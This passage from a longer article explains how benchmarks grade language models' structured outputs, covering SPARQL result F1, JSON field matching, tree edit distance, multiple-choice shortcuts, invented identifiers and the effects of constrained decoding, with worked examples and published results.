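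The hardest choice is how to compare columns. If someone asks for the most populous county in South Dakota, a model may return the county and its population, which most people would welcome. An exact comparison marks this answer wrong if the gold result contains only the county. The example comes from *SPINACH* (2024), a dataset of real questions about Wikidata whose queries return 2.5 columns on average. *SPINACH* introduced a version of F1 that ignores extra columns, and Walter and Bast adopted it.

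Suppose the question is whom Anna manages and how old they are. The gold result is:

| Person | Age |
|---|---|
| Paul | 41 |
| Mia | 29 |

The model's query returns:

| Person | City | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | Leipzig | 41 |
| Mia | Leipzig | 28 |
| Tom | Leipzig | 35 |

The grader computes, for each pair of rows, the share of the gold row's values that the model's row contains. It then pairs up the rows so that the total is as high as possible. Paul's row contains both gold values and gets 1, and Mia's contains one of two and gets 0.5. Tom's row shares no value with either gold row and stays unpaired. The true positives are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the false negatives are the missing 0.5, and Tom is one false positive:

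F1 = 2 × 1.5 / (2 × 1.5 + 1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The city column doesn't lower the score, but the extra row does. Pairing the rows takes a lot of computation for large results, so Walter and Bast go back to an exact F1 above 1,024 rows. A harmless extra column can therefore lower the score of a result that long.

*SPARQL-LLM* (2025) uses a simpler method, flattening results with several columns into one collection of values before computing F1. This discards the information about which values belong to the same row. If a model swaps two people's ages, giving Paul's as 29 and Mia's as 41, the flattened result still matches the gold one and scores 1. Under the SPINACH rule, each row has one correct value, and F1 is 0.67.

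The SPINACH rule can give full marks to a wrong answer because it compares the values in a row regardless of their columns. If the question is who manages whom, and the correct row has Anna as the manager and Paul as her employee, a row with their roles swapped also gets full marks. A query that returns twenty properties of the right county also scores 1, even if the reader has to find the answer among them.

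These details can change published scores. The SPINACH agent, a system built on GPT-4o, had an F1 of 45.3% on the dataset's test questions in 2024. When Walter and Bast regraded its original predictions under their own conditions, they got 39.2%. They don't explain the difference, but changes in Wikidata may have contributed, as may leaving out the questions with empty results.

### Comparing JSON records

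JSON has no query to run, so the usual method is to compare values field by field. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, first flatten each record into a list of paths, where a path gives the position of a single value. A gold record with Paul's name and languages becomes:

```text
name         "Paul Lindt"
languages.0  "German"
languages.1  "English"
```

Their main measure, Value Accuracy, is the share of gold paths at which the model has exactly the gold value:

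Value Accuracy = gold paths with an identical value / all gold paths

If the model lists English before German, `languages.0` and `languages.1` both hold the wrong value. The two correct languages score 0 out of 2, and the whole record scores 1/3. Singh and colleagues chose this deliberately because order matters for the lines of a receipt or the turns of a conversation, but they acknowledge that it is too harsh for lists whose order means nothing. Even for ordered lists, the penalty can be disproportionate. If a model leaves out the first of ten different receipt lines, the other nine shift position and the receipt scores 0 out of 10.

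A correct answer can also be marked wrong because it is worded differently. In an example by Singh and colleagues, the gold record lists a film director's name, his nationality as "American", and the fact that he is dead. A model that writes "United States" for the nationality gets 0 for that field and 2/3 for the record.

They therefore report a softer measure as well, which they call Faithfulness. It splits both values into words, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and computes a token F1:

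token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the gold value + words in the model's value)

For "American film director" against "American", this is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. The formula gives these results for four pairs of values from the benchmark's examples:

| Gold value | Model's value | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | 0 | 0 |
| American | American film director | 0 | 0.5 |
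| December 1st | First of December | 0 | 0.4 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | 0 | 0.57 |

The age range scores highest, although it is the only value that is plainly false. The date is right but scores lower, and "United States", which most readers would accept, scores zero. Token F1 measures shared words, so a long phrase with one wrong number can still score well. It is useful for finding answers that are close to the gold text, but it doesn't measure whether the difference matters.

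### Measuring the distance between trees

A JSON record is also a tree, with the whole record as the root and its fields as branches. Tree edit distance is the lowest total weight of the insertions, deletions and renamings that turn one tree into another. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) gives every edit a weight of 1 and uses the distance to detect nesting errors, such as an address that belongs to a user but appears at the top level of the record. It scores the values separately.

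Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, adapted the idea to language-model output. They wanted to measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, but the method can also compare an answer with a gold record. STED, short for Semantic Tree Edit Distance, counts an edit as smaller if the old and new text have similar meanings. It estimates this similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A field named `userName` can therefore match one named `user_name`.

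At every level of the tree, STED pairs the children so that the total cost is as low as possible, whatever their order. The similarity at that level is

STED = 1 − min(1, (d + 0.1 × u) / m)

where d is the cost of the pairing, u is the difference in the number of children, and m is the larger of the two numbers. For Paul's languages in reverse order, d and u are both 0, so STED is 1 where Value Accuracy gave 0 out of 2. A missing item is cheap. If the gold list has three languages, the model gives two of them, and d covers only the matched pairs, the list scores 1 − 0.1/3 ≈ 0.97.

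Wang and colleagues tested STED on altered copies of 75 JSON records. Copies with paraphrased values rightly scored high, with an average similarity of 0.981, but copies with changes of meaning still averaged 0.954. Wang and colleagues suggest that users set a threshold between the two kinds of change. Any threshold would misjudge many records, because the averages are so close and the scores for changes of meaning have a standard deviation of 0.039. The averages are close partly because some copies had only a tenth of their content altered. A single wrong value among forty hardly changes the score, even though it may be the value that matters.

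STED also ignores order everywhere, so it would accept the steps of a recipe in reverse. With Drchal's Object Aligner, a software library, whoever writes the schema marks each list as ordered or unordered and chooses how to compare and weight each field's values. This takes more work than a universal rule, but it leaves the decision to someone who knows what the data is for.

Object Aligner also handles records that refer to each other by number. In Drchal's example, a gold record lists six people, numbered 1 to 6, and states who mentors whom. The model's record lists five of them, numbered 90 to 94 in a different order. Every mentorship is correct, but comparing the numbers would find none of them. This is the same problem as with blank nodes, and Object Aligner solves it similarly, by using each person's details and links to work out which numbers correspond. Two engineers named Dave have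 identical details, so the program can distinguish them only by their mentors. The model's record scores 0.77 because it leaves out an intern, swaps two items of an ordered agenda, misspells a third and gets a year wrong.

### Gates and weighted sums

A benchmark that checks syntax, schema and values has to decide what happens to the values when an earlier check fails. Singh and colleagues use a gate. They multiply the score for the values by

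h = parses × has an object or list at the top × fits the schema

Each factor is 1 or 0, so one failure makes the score 0. If a model gives Paul's age as the string `"41"` where the schema requires an integer, his record scores 0 even though his name and city are correct.

A weighted sum, like the ones in LLM-KG-Bench, adds up the checks' weighted scores instead. With weights of 0.2 for fitting the schema and 0.8 for the values, the same record would get 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. LLM-KG-Bench's score for repaired graphs combines both methods, since its weighted sum counts the triples only if the graph parses.

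The gate suits a system that stores valid records and rejects all others, because a rejected record is worthless there, however good its contents. The weighted sum suits work on improving a model or a prompt. Drchal uses Object Aligner to guide a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions with better scores. If every output fails the gate, every prompt scores 0, and the program can't identify one that is almost right. In Drchal's experiments, the graded score improved results on some datasets and made no clear difference on the others.

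A gate also lowers the average score of a model that often writes invalid outputs. On the text part of their benchmark, Singh and colleagues report a Value Accuracy of 0.830 for GLM-4.7, the best of the 21 models they tested, and 0.693 for GPT-OSS-20B, the worst. But only 85.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs were valid, compared with 97.2% of GLM-4.7's. Dividing each score by the share of valid outputs gives about 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 0.81 for GPT-OSS-20B, so about two thirds of the gap comes from invalid outputs. If a user can make GPT-OSS-20B write valid JSON, it might be nearly as accurate as GLM-4.7.

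A gate can give a score of zero to a record with only one small error. Singh and colleagues add a gate that compares the model's paths with the gold paths and, for text, sets the score to zero if their F1 is below 0.95. Suppose the gold record has Paul's name and three languages, and the model gets all four values right but adds a fourth language at the end. Value Accuracy before the gate is 1, because every gold value matches. But the paths have a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 1, so their F1 is 0.89 and the record scores 0. In a record with ten or more gold values, one extra value would pass the gate without lowering the score. For images and audio, Singh and colleagues use a softer gate, which would multiply the score of Paul's record by (0.89/0.90)² ≈ 0.98.

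### Choosing how strict to be

When a grader relaxes a rule, it accepts everything it accepted before and some further outputs. This can correct false fails, but it can also create false passes. The SPINACH rule correctly accepts the answer with the county's population but wrongly accepts the row that swaps manager and employee. Ignoring the order of lists correctly accepts Paul's languages but wrongly accepts the reversed recipe.

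Relaxing a rule doesn't always improve the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Of the four pairs in the table, a grader that accepted every value with a token F1 of at least 0.5 would accept the false age range and the nationality with an occupation attached, and reject "United States" and "First of December". Exact match also wrongly rejects the last two, but it correctly rejects the age range.

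How strict a grader should be depends on its use. A program that pays invoices without human review should have a strict grader, since a false pass would hide errors that cost money. In comparisons of research systems, a strict rule can hide most of the progress. The SPINACH agent scored 45.3% on F1, which gives partial credit, but the same answers were completely right for only 16.4% of the questions, even with extra columns allowed.

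Benchmark makers can measure the effect of a looser grading rule by reading the outputs on which it disagrees with the strict one. If the strict rule accepts 700 of 1,000 outputs and the looser rule accepts the same 700 plus 80 more, they need to read only those 80 to choose between the rules. If 60 of the 80 are right, the looser rule removes 60 false fails and adds 20 false passes.

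## What do these benchmarks catch that multiple-choice tests miss?

Multiple choice avoids most of these decisions about strictness, such as whether row order matters or whether "United States" should be accepted in place of "American". The same few lines of code can grade questions on law, medicine and databases, without a parser for each notation or a database to run queries on.

Multiple-choice tests can also be much larger because they are easier to grade. Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024), in *CodeMMLU*, argue this for programming, where most benchmarks run the model's code against test cases. HumanEval, a well-known benchmark of this kind, has 164 problems, while CodeMMLU has nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions, many of them on subjects such as software design, where there is often nothing to run. If a model gets about half the questions right, the standard error of its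 score (the typical error from which questions happen to be in the test) is about 4 percentage points with 164 questions and 0.4 with 20,000.

### Choosing and producing

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that choosing an answer is a different problem from producing one. Most questions have many correct answers if every wording counts, and a model that answers freely has to produce one of them. In a multiple-choice test, the model is given a correct answer along with some wrong ones and only has to tell them apart.

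One example comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each. The task is to find the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The correct answer is 0, because the gas gains as much entropy as its surroundings lose. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. That value wasn't among the options, so the model picked the closest one, 3.2 J/K. If the answer key had listed 3.2 J/K, the model would have earned the point even though it had calculated a different value.

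Choosing a correct answer can be harder than writing one. Chandak and colleagues compare producing an answer to throwing a dart, which is easier with a bigger board. Similarly, a correct query is easier to produce because it can be written in many ways. Choosing between one correct query and three almost correct ones may depend on a detail that the model would have got right in its own version.

### Right answers without the question

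Chandak and colleagues tested how often a model could pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the options from the benchmark's training set or, if it had none, from half of the test set, and then measured its accuracy on held-out items.

The last column of this table corrects for guessing. It gives the share of questions the model must have solved from the options, assuming it guessed at random on the rest. For MMLU-Pro, this is (0.41 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.34.

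| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how a text continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

Some of the clues are easy to see. In the question about nitrogen, the correct option is the only one without a unit. In a biology question, the correct option is a much longer list than the others. Removing such clues is hard. Other researchers had made GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, partly because models could often answer without the question. But the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). Adding more options doesn't necessarily help either. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to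 write extra wrong options, and these seem to have made the correct ones easier to spot.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove that models normally use such shortcuts. A model that sees the question may answer it instead. They had also trained their model on the options from the same benchmark. Without this training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, still more than twice the rate for guessing. So a high multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, but these figures don't show how much of a particular model's score comes from shortcuts.

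### How well the scores match real ability

The MATH benchmark allows a more direct test because a program can check free-form answers to its problems by fixed rules. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve the hardest MATH problems and treated the program's grades as correct. For each problem, they compared these grades with those from a multiple-choice version and several other methods.

They measured agreement with Scott's pi, because the plain share of matching verdicts can mislead. If 70% of the answers are correct, a useless grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's pi subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

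π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = ((p + q) / 2)² + (1 − (p + q) / 2)²

Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p and q are the shares of answers that the two methods mark correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose a model can really solve 50 of 100 problems, gets 70 right in the multiple-choice version, and the two results agree on 64 problems. The average of 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.6, so Pₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and π = (0.64 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.25. The useless grader, with p = 0.7 and q = 1, gets about −0.18.

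| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with a reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B does the same | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model labels each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

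When standard multiple choice disagreed with the truth, 85% of the time it marked a problem as solved that the model had not solved in its free answer. Labelling each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from comparing free answers with the reference. But its agreement score (π) was only 0.43, so it must have marked many individual problems wrongly, with errors in both directions that cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

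The value of 0.26 comes from one model with 7 billion parameters on problems that were hard for it. If a model can already solve nearly all the problems, the options could help it on only a few.

### What only a written answer can contain

The question of whom Anna manages could also be a multiple-choice question:

```text
A   SELECT ?person WHERE { :anna :manages ?person . }
B   SELECT ?person WHERE { ?person :manages :anna . }
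C   SELECT ?person WHERE { :anna :worksIn ?person . }
D   SELECT ?person WHERE { ?person :worksIn :leipzig . }
```

To choose A, a model has to identify the direction of the triple and the property that expresses the relationship. But the question supplies all four queries, so the model can't leave out a bracket or make up a property such as `:supervises`. Multiple-choice questions can include options with grammar errors, and CodeMMLU has more than 6,000 questions on the syntax of programming languages. These test whether a model can identify correct syntax, but a model that can do this may still make a mistake when it writes forty lines.

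A written answer can also break formatting instructions, as the reply that opened with "Sure!" did, or leave a required field out of a JSON record. It can also be partly right, like the Turtle graph that wrongly listed Paul as Anna's boss but still earned an F1 of 0.75. A multiple-choice grader would give that model 0 or 1, depending on which option it picked.

### Invented identifiers

Made-up identifiers are a common problem in SPARQL because a query has to use the graph's exact identifiers. Diallo, Reyd and Zouaq (2024), in *A comprehensive evaluation of neural SPARQL query generation from natural language questions*, compared many models and classified their errors. They separated identifiers that exist but are wrong from "fake" ones that don't exist. For example, when the question was about Philip Novak's interests, one query asked for those of Timothy Morton, who is also in the graph.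 Another query contained `w:Pq31`, which doesn't identify anything, instead of `wdt:P31`.

BART, a small language model from 2019, made both kinds of error. On DBpedia questions, 52% of its errors were existing but wrong identifiers and 15% were fake ones. On Wikidata questions, the figures were 51% and 3%. Diallo and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the identifiers. A misspelt DBpedia name usually refers to nothing, but Wikidata identifiers are numbers, and a wrong number often belongs to something else. Wikidata errors are therefore harder to notice in practice, since a query with a fake identifier typically returns nothing, while a query about the wrong person can return a plausible answer.

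Diallo and colleagues also tested models with a copy mechanism, which copies identifiers from an annotated question into the query. These models produced no fake identifiers, but they still copied wrong ones. Selecting from a list of valid names is closer to multiple choice, and it prevents the model from inventing identifiers.

Larger models have the problem too. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025) gave GPT-4o 25 examples and had it write queries for the Wikidata questions in LC-QuAD 2.0. By their count, 81% of the queries contained at least one invented identifier. When the prompt listed identifiers that seemed relevant to the question, the figure fell to 5%.

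The 81% is probably too high, because Sharma and colleagues counted an identifier as invented if it was missing from a list of those used in the dataset, and Wikidata has many others. Some of the "invented" identifiers must be real ones for the wrong thing, which is the usual error on Wikidata, judging by the results for BART. Unaided, GPT-4o used exactly the right identifiers for people, places and other things in 7% of its queries, and exactly the right properties in 50%.

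Sharma and colleagues propose having the model describe each thing in words and a separate program insert the closest match from the list of identifiers. This reduced invented identifiers to 0.01%, as expected when every identifier comes from the list. But only 51% of GPT-4o's queries matched the gold query, even though the comparison ignored variable names and the order of the triples. Checking that all identifiers exist is useful, but it misses many wrong queries.

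### The same problems in both forms

If models ranked the same when choosing answers as when writing them, researchers could compare models using the cheaper multiple-choice test. Nguyen Manh and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. They turned the problems into multiple-choice questions by having language models write wrong solutions, all of which ran but passed fewer than half of the test cases. They put the correct solution in each of the four answer positions in turn, and the last column below shows the average over those positions.

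| Model | Written code | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 72% | 6% | 91% | 75% | 46% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 56% | 1% | 82% | 75% | 56% | 54% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 46% | 4% | 1% | 94% | 16% | 29% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% | 23% | 74% | 72% | 63% | 58% |

Of the ten models in this comparison, Mixtral scored lowest at writing code but had the highest average score at choosing the correct code from a set of options. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rises to about 0.6 without Mixtral, so ten models are too few for a precise figure. The position of the correct option also had a large effect on scores. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct scored 94% when the correct option was C and 1% when it was B, which suggests that it mostly answered C.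 Stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4o, were more consistent.

Nguyen Manh and colleagues argue that tests that ask models to write code overstate how well they understand it, because a model may have seen the published solutions in training and reproduce them. This is a serious concern for an old and popular benchmark like HumanEval. But their multiple-choice results are weak evidence for the claim, since a model that tends to answer C would fail many of the questions whether or not it understood the code. A better argument for their claim is that some models, such as DeepSeek-Coder in the tests by Meyer and colleagues, write good queries but can't reliably work out what a query returns, which a test that only asks for queries would miss.

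Chandak and colleagues also compared the rankings of 17 models from mid-2025 or earlier on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. Several rankings changed significantly when the models had to answer without options. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rise, while some open models fell, including Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best scored about 60%.

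*TestGenEval* (2024), a benchmark in which models write software tests, adds weaker evidence. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with HumanEval scores and less strongly with MMLU scores. But MMLU covers general knowledge, so the difference may come from its subject as much as from its multiple-choice format.

### Free answers without a formal notation

Benchmarks can also avoid these shortcuts by using answers in ordinary language instead of JSON or SPARQL. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model answers without seeing any options and a second model checks whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, recent models used as graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The total cost was similar to or lower than that of multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they had options,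 often because they solved the problem first and then went through the options.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question, because many multiple-choice questions are unclear without their options and others have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for these reasons. The losses were especially large in law, psychology and history, so multiple choice still covers some subjects better. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague replies or several answers at once.

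They suggest running the output instead for tasks such as coding, and the same reasoning applies to queries. A program can also check a requirement that no single reference answer could cover. For example, countless graphs meet the size requirement for the invented social network in LLM-KG-Bench.

### Knowledge of the subject and of the notation

On a structured task, a model that knows the subject can look ignorant because it is bad at the notation. This is clearest when researchers have models answer the same questions in several notations. *SM3-Text-to-Query* (2024) has models translate medical questions into SQL, SPARQL and the query languages of the databases MongoDB and Neo4j. Models know some of these languages better than others, perhaps because they have seen more of them. In August 2024, the programming forum Stack Overflow had about 673,000 posts tagged SQL and 6,000 tagged SPARQL.

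In *SM3-Text-to-Query*, information about the structure of the database more than doubled the models' accuracy in every query language except SPARQL, where it made little or no difference. Example queries helped with SPARQL even when they had little to do with the question. This suggests that the models' main difficulty with SPARQL was knowing how to write a query at all.

In other cases the notation is the easy part. Diallo and colleagues trained T5-small, a model with only about 60 million parameters, to write SPARQL for Wikidata. It answered 13% of the questions correctly when it had to supply the identifiers itself, and 94% when the question already contained them. The model could clearly write SPARQL of this kind but could not reliably supply the identifiers. The questions followed fixed templates, which made the rest of the query easy to learn.

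Comparisons between notations are also misleading if the data change along with the notation. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports 16.7% accuracy with SQL and 54.2% with SPARQL on questions about a company database. The SPARQL queries ran on a knowledge graph made from that database, so the result doesn't show that models write SPARQL better than SQL. The gain may come from the clearer names and links in the graph.

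A benchmark can separate the two skills to some extent by asking the same question with and without the notation. Meyer and colleagues do this with a task in which the model reads a small graph and lists the answer without writing a query. If a model can do this but fails to write the query, it probably struggles with SPARQL rather than with the question or the data. The graph's notation also matters, since across all the models this task was easier with the graph in Turtle, while counting links was easier in JSON-LD.

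The cause of a failed SPARQL query matters when a company tries to fix the problem, because example queries help a model that doesn't know SPARQL, and a list of identifiers helps one that doesn't know the graph.

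## How often is well-formed JSON wrong?

Software can do much of the work of keeping JSON well-formed. A user submits a schema with the prompt, and the program that runs the model blocks any text that would violate the schema. Some benchmarks test only whether this works. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, built from 9,558 real schemas from GitHub, function-calling data and the configuration files of widely used software.

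### Forcing the output to fit

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks a token based on those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the program first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

Suppose a model has written this much of Paul Lindt's record:

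```text
{ "name": "Paul Lindt", "age":
```

The schema requires the age to be an integer. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to `41`, 0.1 to `14` and 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would start the string `"41"`. The program removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 for `41` and 0.25 for `14`. The age will have the right type, but it will be wrong one time in four because the schema also allows 14.

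If the model finishes the record and the program enforces the whole schema, the output will parse and match the schema. But a long record may hit the output limit and stop in the middle, and most programs support only part of JSON Schema.

Geng and colleagues compared six systems: the open-source programs Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar, and the built-in versions from OpenAI and Google. They had a model write one record for each schema and checked each record with a validator. The table gives the share of schemas for which the record was valid.

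| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 52% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 28% | 9% |

OpenAI's low figures come from caution. Its system accepted only 9% of the hard schemas and rejected the rest, but its records for those 9% were all valid. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas and produced a valid record for fewer than half of them. A separate check with the official test suite for JSON Schema points the same way. The suite covers 45 features of the language, and XGrammar let through at least one invalid record for 38 of them, compared with one for Guidance. (The Guidance project hosts the benchmark.)

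This test has no answer key, so a record full of nonsense counts as a success if it fits the schema. It also compares programs more than models, since the open-source programs all ran the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models in *StructEval* on 44 types of task in 18 formats. For text formats such as JSON, 20% of the score is for parsing and 80% is for the presence of certain paths. In a task about an invented scientific article, for example, the grader checks for `authors[0].name` and `publication.year`. Checking for paths is reasonable here because an invented article has no correct year. In other tasks, the model converts a file from one format to another, and the same check would miss an error if the model swapped two names.

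The best model, o1-mini, scored 75.58 out of 100. Every model scored above 95 at writing Markdown or HTML from a description, but below 50 at writing diagrams in the Mermaid language. A test of form can therefore still distinguish between models if the notation is unusual enough.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format rules may harm a model's reasoning. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, reasoning problems such as the mathematical word problems in GSM8K. The models answered in ordinary language or in a format such as JSON, and they usually did worse as the rules became stricter.

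Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task about joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field when JSON mode was on. A model generates text in order, so the reasoning it wrote could not affect the answer.

Syntax errors probably explain another part. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of the GSM8K problems when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 23% when it also gave a schema. Tam and colleagues report that about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems didn't parse. They argue that parsing was not the main problem overall, because Llama 3 8B lost 38 percentage points on the last-letter task with almost no parsing errors. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did no harm, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

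Will Kurt replied the same year that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and a schema that put the reasoning first. Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.1% of the GSM8K problems without constrained decoding and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the program. Scores on the other two tasks rose by up to about three points.

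Blocking tokens can still cause errors in principle. Geng and colleagues give the invented example of a model that would write "89,000" where the schema requires a number. The program blocks the comma, which leaves the model partway through an unfamiliar sequence, and it then adds too many zeros and writes 890000.

*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect of the instructions from that of the decoder, and finds that most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking for the format in the prompt. Most open models became less accurate whether or not the decoder enforced the format, while recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting a model reason freely before writing the structured answer recovered most of the loss.

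*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares several ways of getting JSON from GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. With a mode that guarantees only valid JSON, the model solved 51%, nine points fewer than with free reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. With a long schema in the prompt, it solved 34%. When it had to submit its answer as the arguments of a function call, it wrote no reasoning first and solved 10%.

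Very small models may have more trouble with schemas. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema can use up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that the risk is a wrong answer in a valid record. But *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) found that constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and output format. Reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely.

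These results are mostly compatible. The models lose accuracy when the format leaves them no room to work out the answer, and blocking invalid tokens does little harm by itself. Accuracy should fall less when models extract facts from a text than when they do mathematics, because they can usually copy the answer from the text.

### Valid records with wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2026, tests extraction of this kind. Each record has a source text, a question, a schema and a gold answer. There are 5,000 text records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 image records from scanned and other PDF documents, and 115 audio records from recorded meetings. The models receive only text, even for the image and audio records, because Singh and colleagues supply the documents as recognised text and the meetings as human transcripts.

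They tested 21 models and turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. On the text records, 18 of the 21 wrote output that fitted the schema more than 95% of the time. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Fits the schema | Values right | Whole record right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 99.1% | 77.4% | 41.6% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
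| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Interfaze-Beta | 97.5% | 82.1% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |

Nemotron and Schematron would have ranked second and third if the benchmark had checked only form, but they ranked 16th and 19th by Value Accuracy, the share of gold values that a model reproduces exactly. GLM-4.7 got the most values and the most records right, although 15 models followed the schema more often.

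The last column is much lower because a single wrong value makes the whole record count as wrong. If a record has four values and a model has a 0.825 probability of getting each one right, the probability that all four are right is 0.825⁴ ≈ 0.46. GPT-5.4's 48.6% is close to that, though the records vary in size.

One of the errors mentioned earlier, an age range of 25 to 35 instead of 15 to 35, comes from a meeting about the target market for a new product. The model wrote:

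```json
{ "target_market_age": "25 to 35" }
```

The model's version parses, has the required field and gives it the right type. A stricter schema that required two integers for the limits would accept it too. Someone planning the product from this record would leave out everybody under 25. Only a comparison with the transcript or the gold record would reveal the mistake.

Other errors are less serious. In one text record, a model changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", although the source didn't mention a nationality. In an image record, a model gave the correct number but left out the prefix "ISBN:", and exact match marks that wrong too.

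This strictness matters most for the audio records. The best Value Accuracy was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and only 23.7% on audio. The audio transcripts average about 7,400 tokens, compared with 900 for the text records, and people in meetings rarely use the wording of a database field. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on audio, scored 46.4% on the softer measure that gives credit for shared words, about twice its Value Accuracy. Many of its "wrong" values must overlap with the gold wording, so its low Value Accuracy does not show that three quarters of what it extracted was false.

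Exact-match scoring can also make a perfect record almost impossible when a field contains free text. In one sample text record, the model must list the nationalities of two film directors, state whether they are the same, and explain its reasoning in a text field. If the explanation is scored like the other fields, hardly any model will match the reference explanation word for word.

The leading models are too close to rank with confidence. Five of them have a Value Accuracy between 82.1% and 83.0% on text, and Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the text records still had errors after review. One of the five, Interfaze-Beta, belongs to their company. The gap between well-formed JSON and correct values is much larger than these uncertainties, but it comes from tests of models from early 2026 or before, mostly without reasoning.

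On the image records, valid formatting still strongly affected the ranking. Gemma-4-31B came first with a Value Accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 55.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But invalid outputs score zero, and 99.5% of Gemma's outputs fitted the schema, compared with only 78.6% of Gemini's. Dividing each score by the share of valid outputs gives an accuracy on valid outputs of about 68% for Gemma and 71% for Gemini, so Gemma's lead comes from producing more valid records.

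### What enforcement changes

Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the audio records with the providers enforcing the schema. The last two columns show Value Accuracy divided by the share of valid outputs.

| Model | Valid, before → after | Value Accuracy, before → after | Before, per valid output | After, per valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
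| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Value Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, almost entirely because the number of valid outputs changed. The valid outputs were about as accurate as before. With only 115 records, differences of a point or less mean little.

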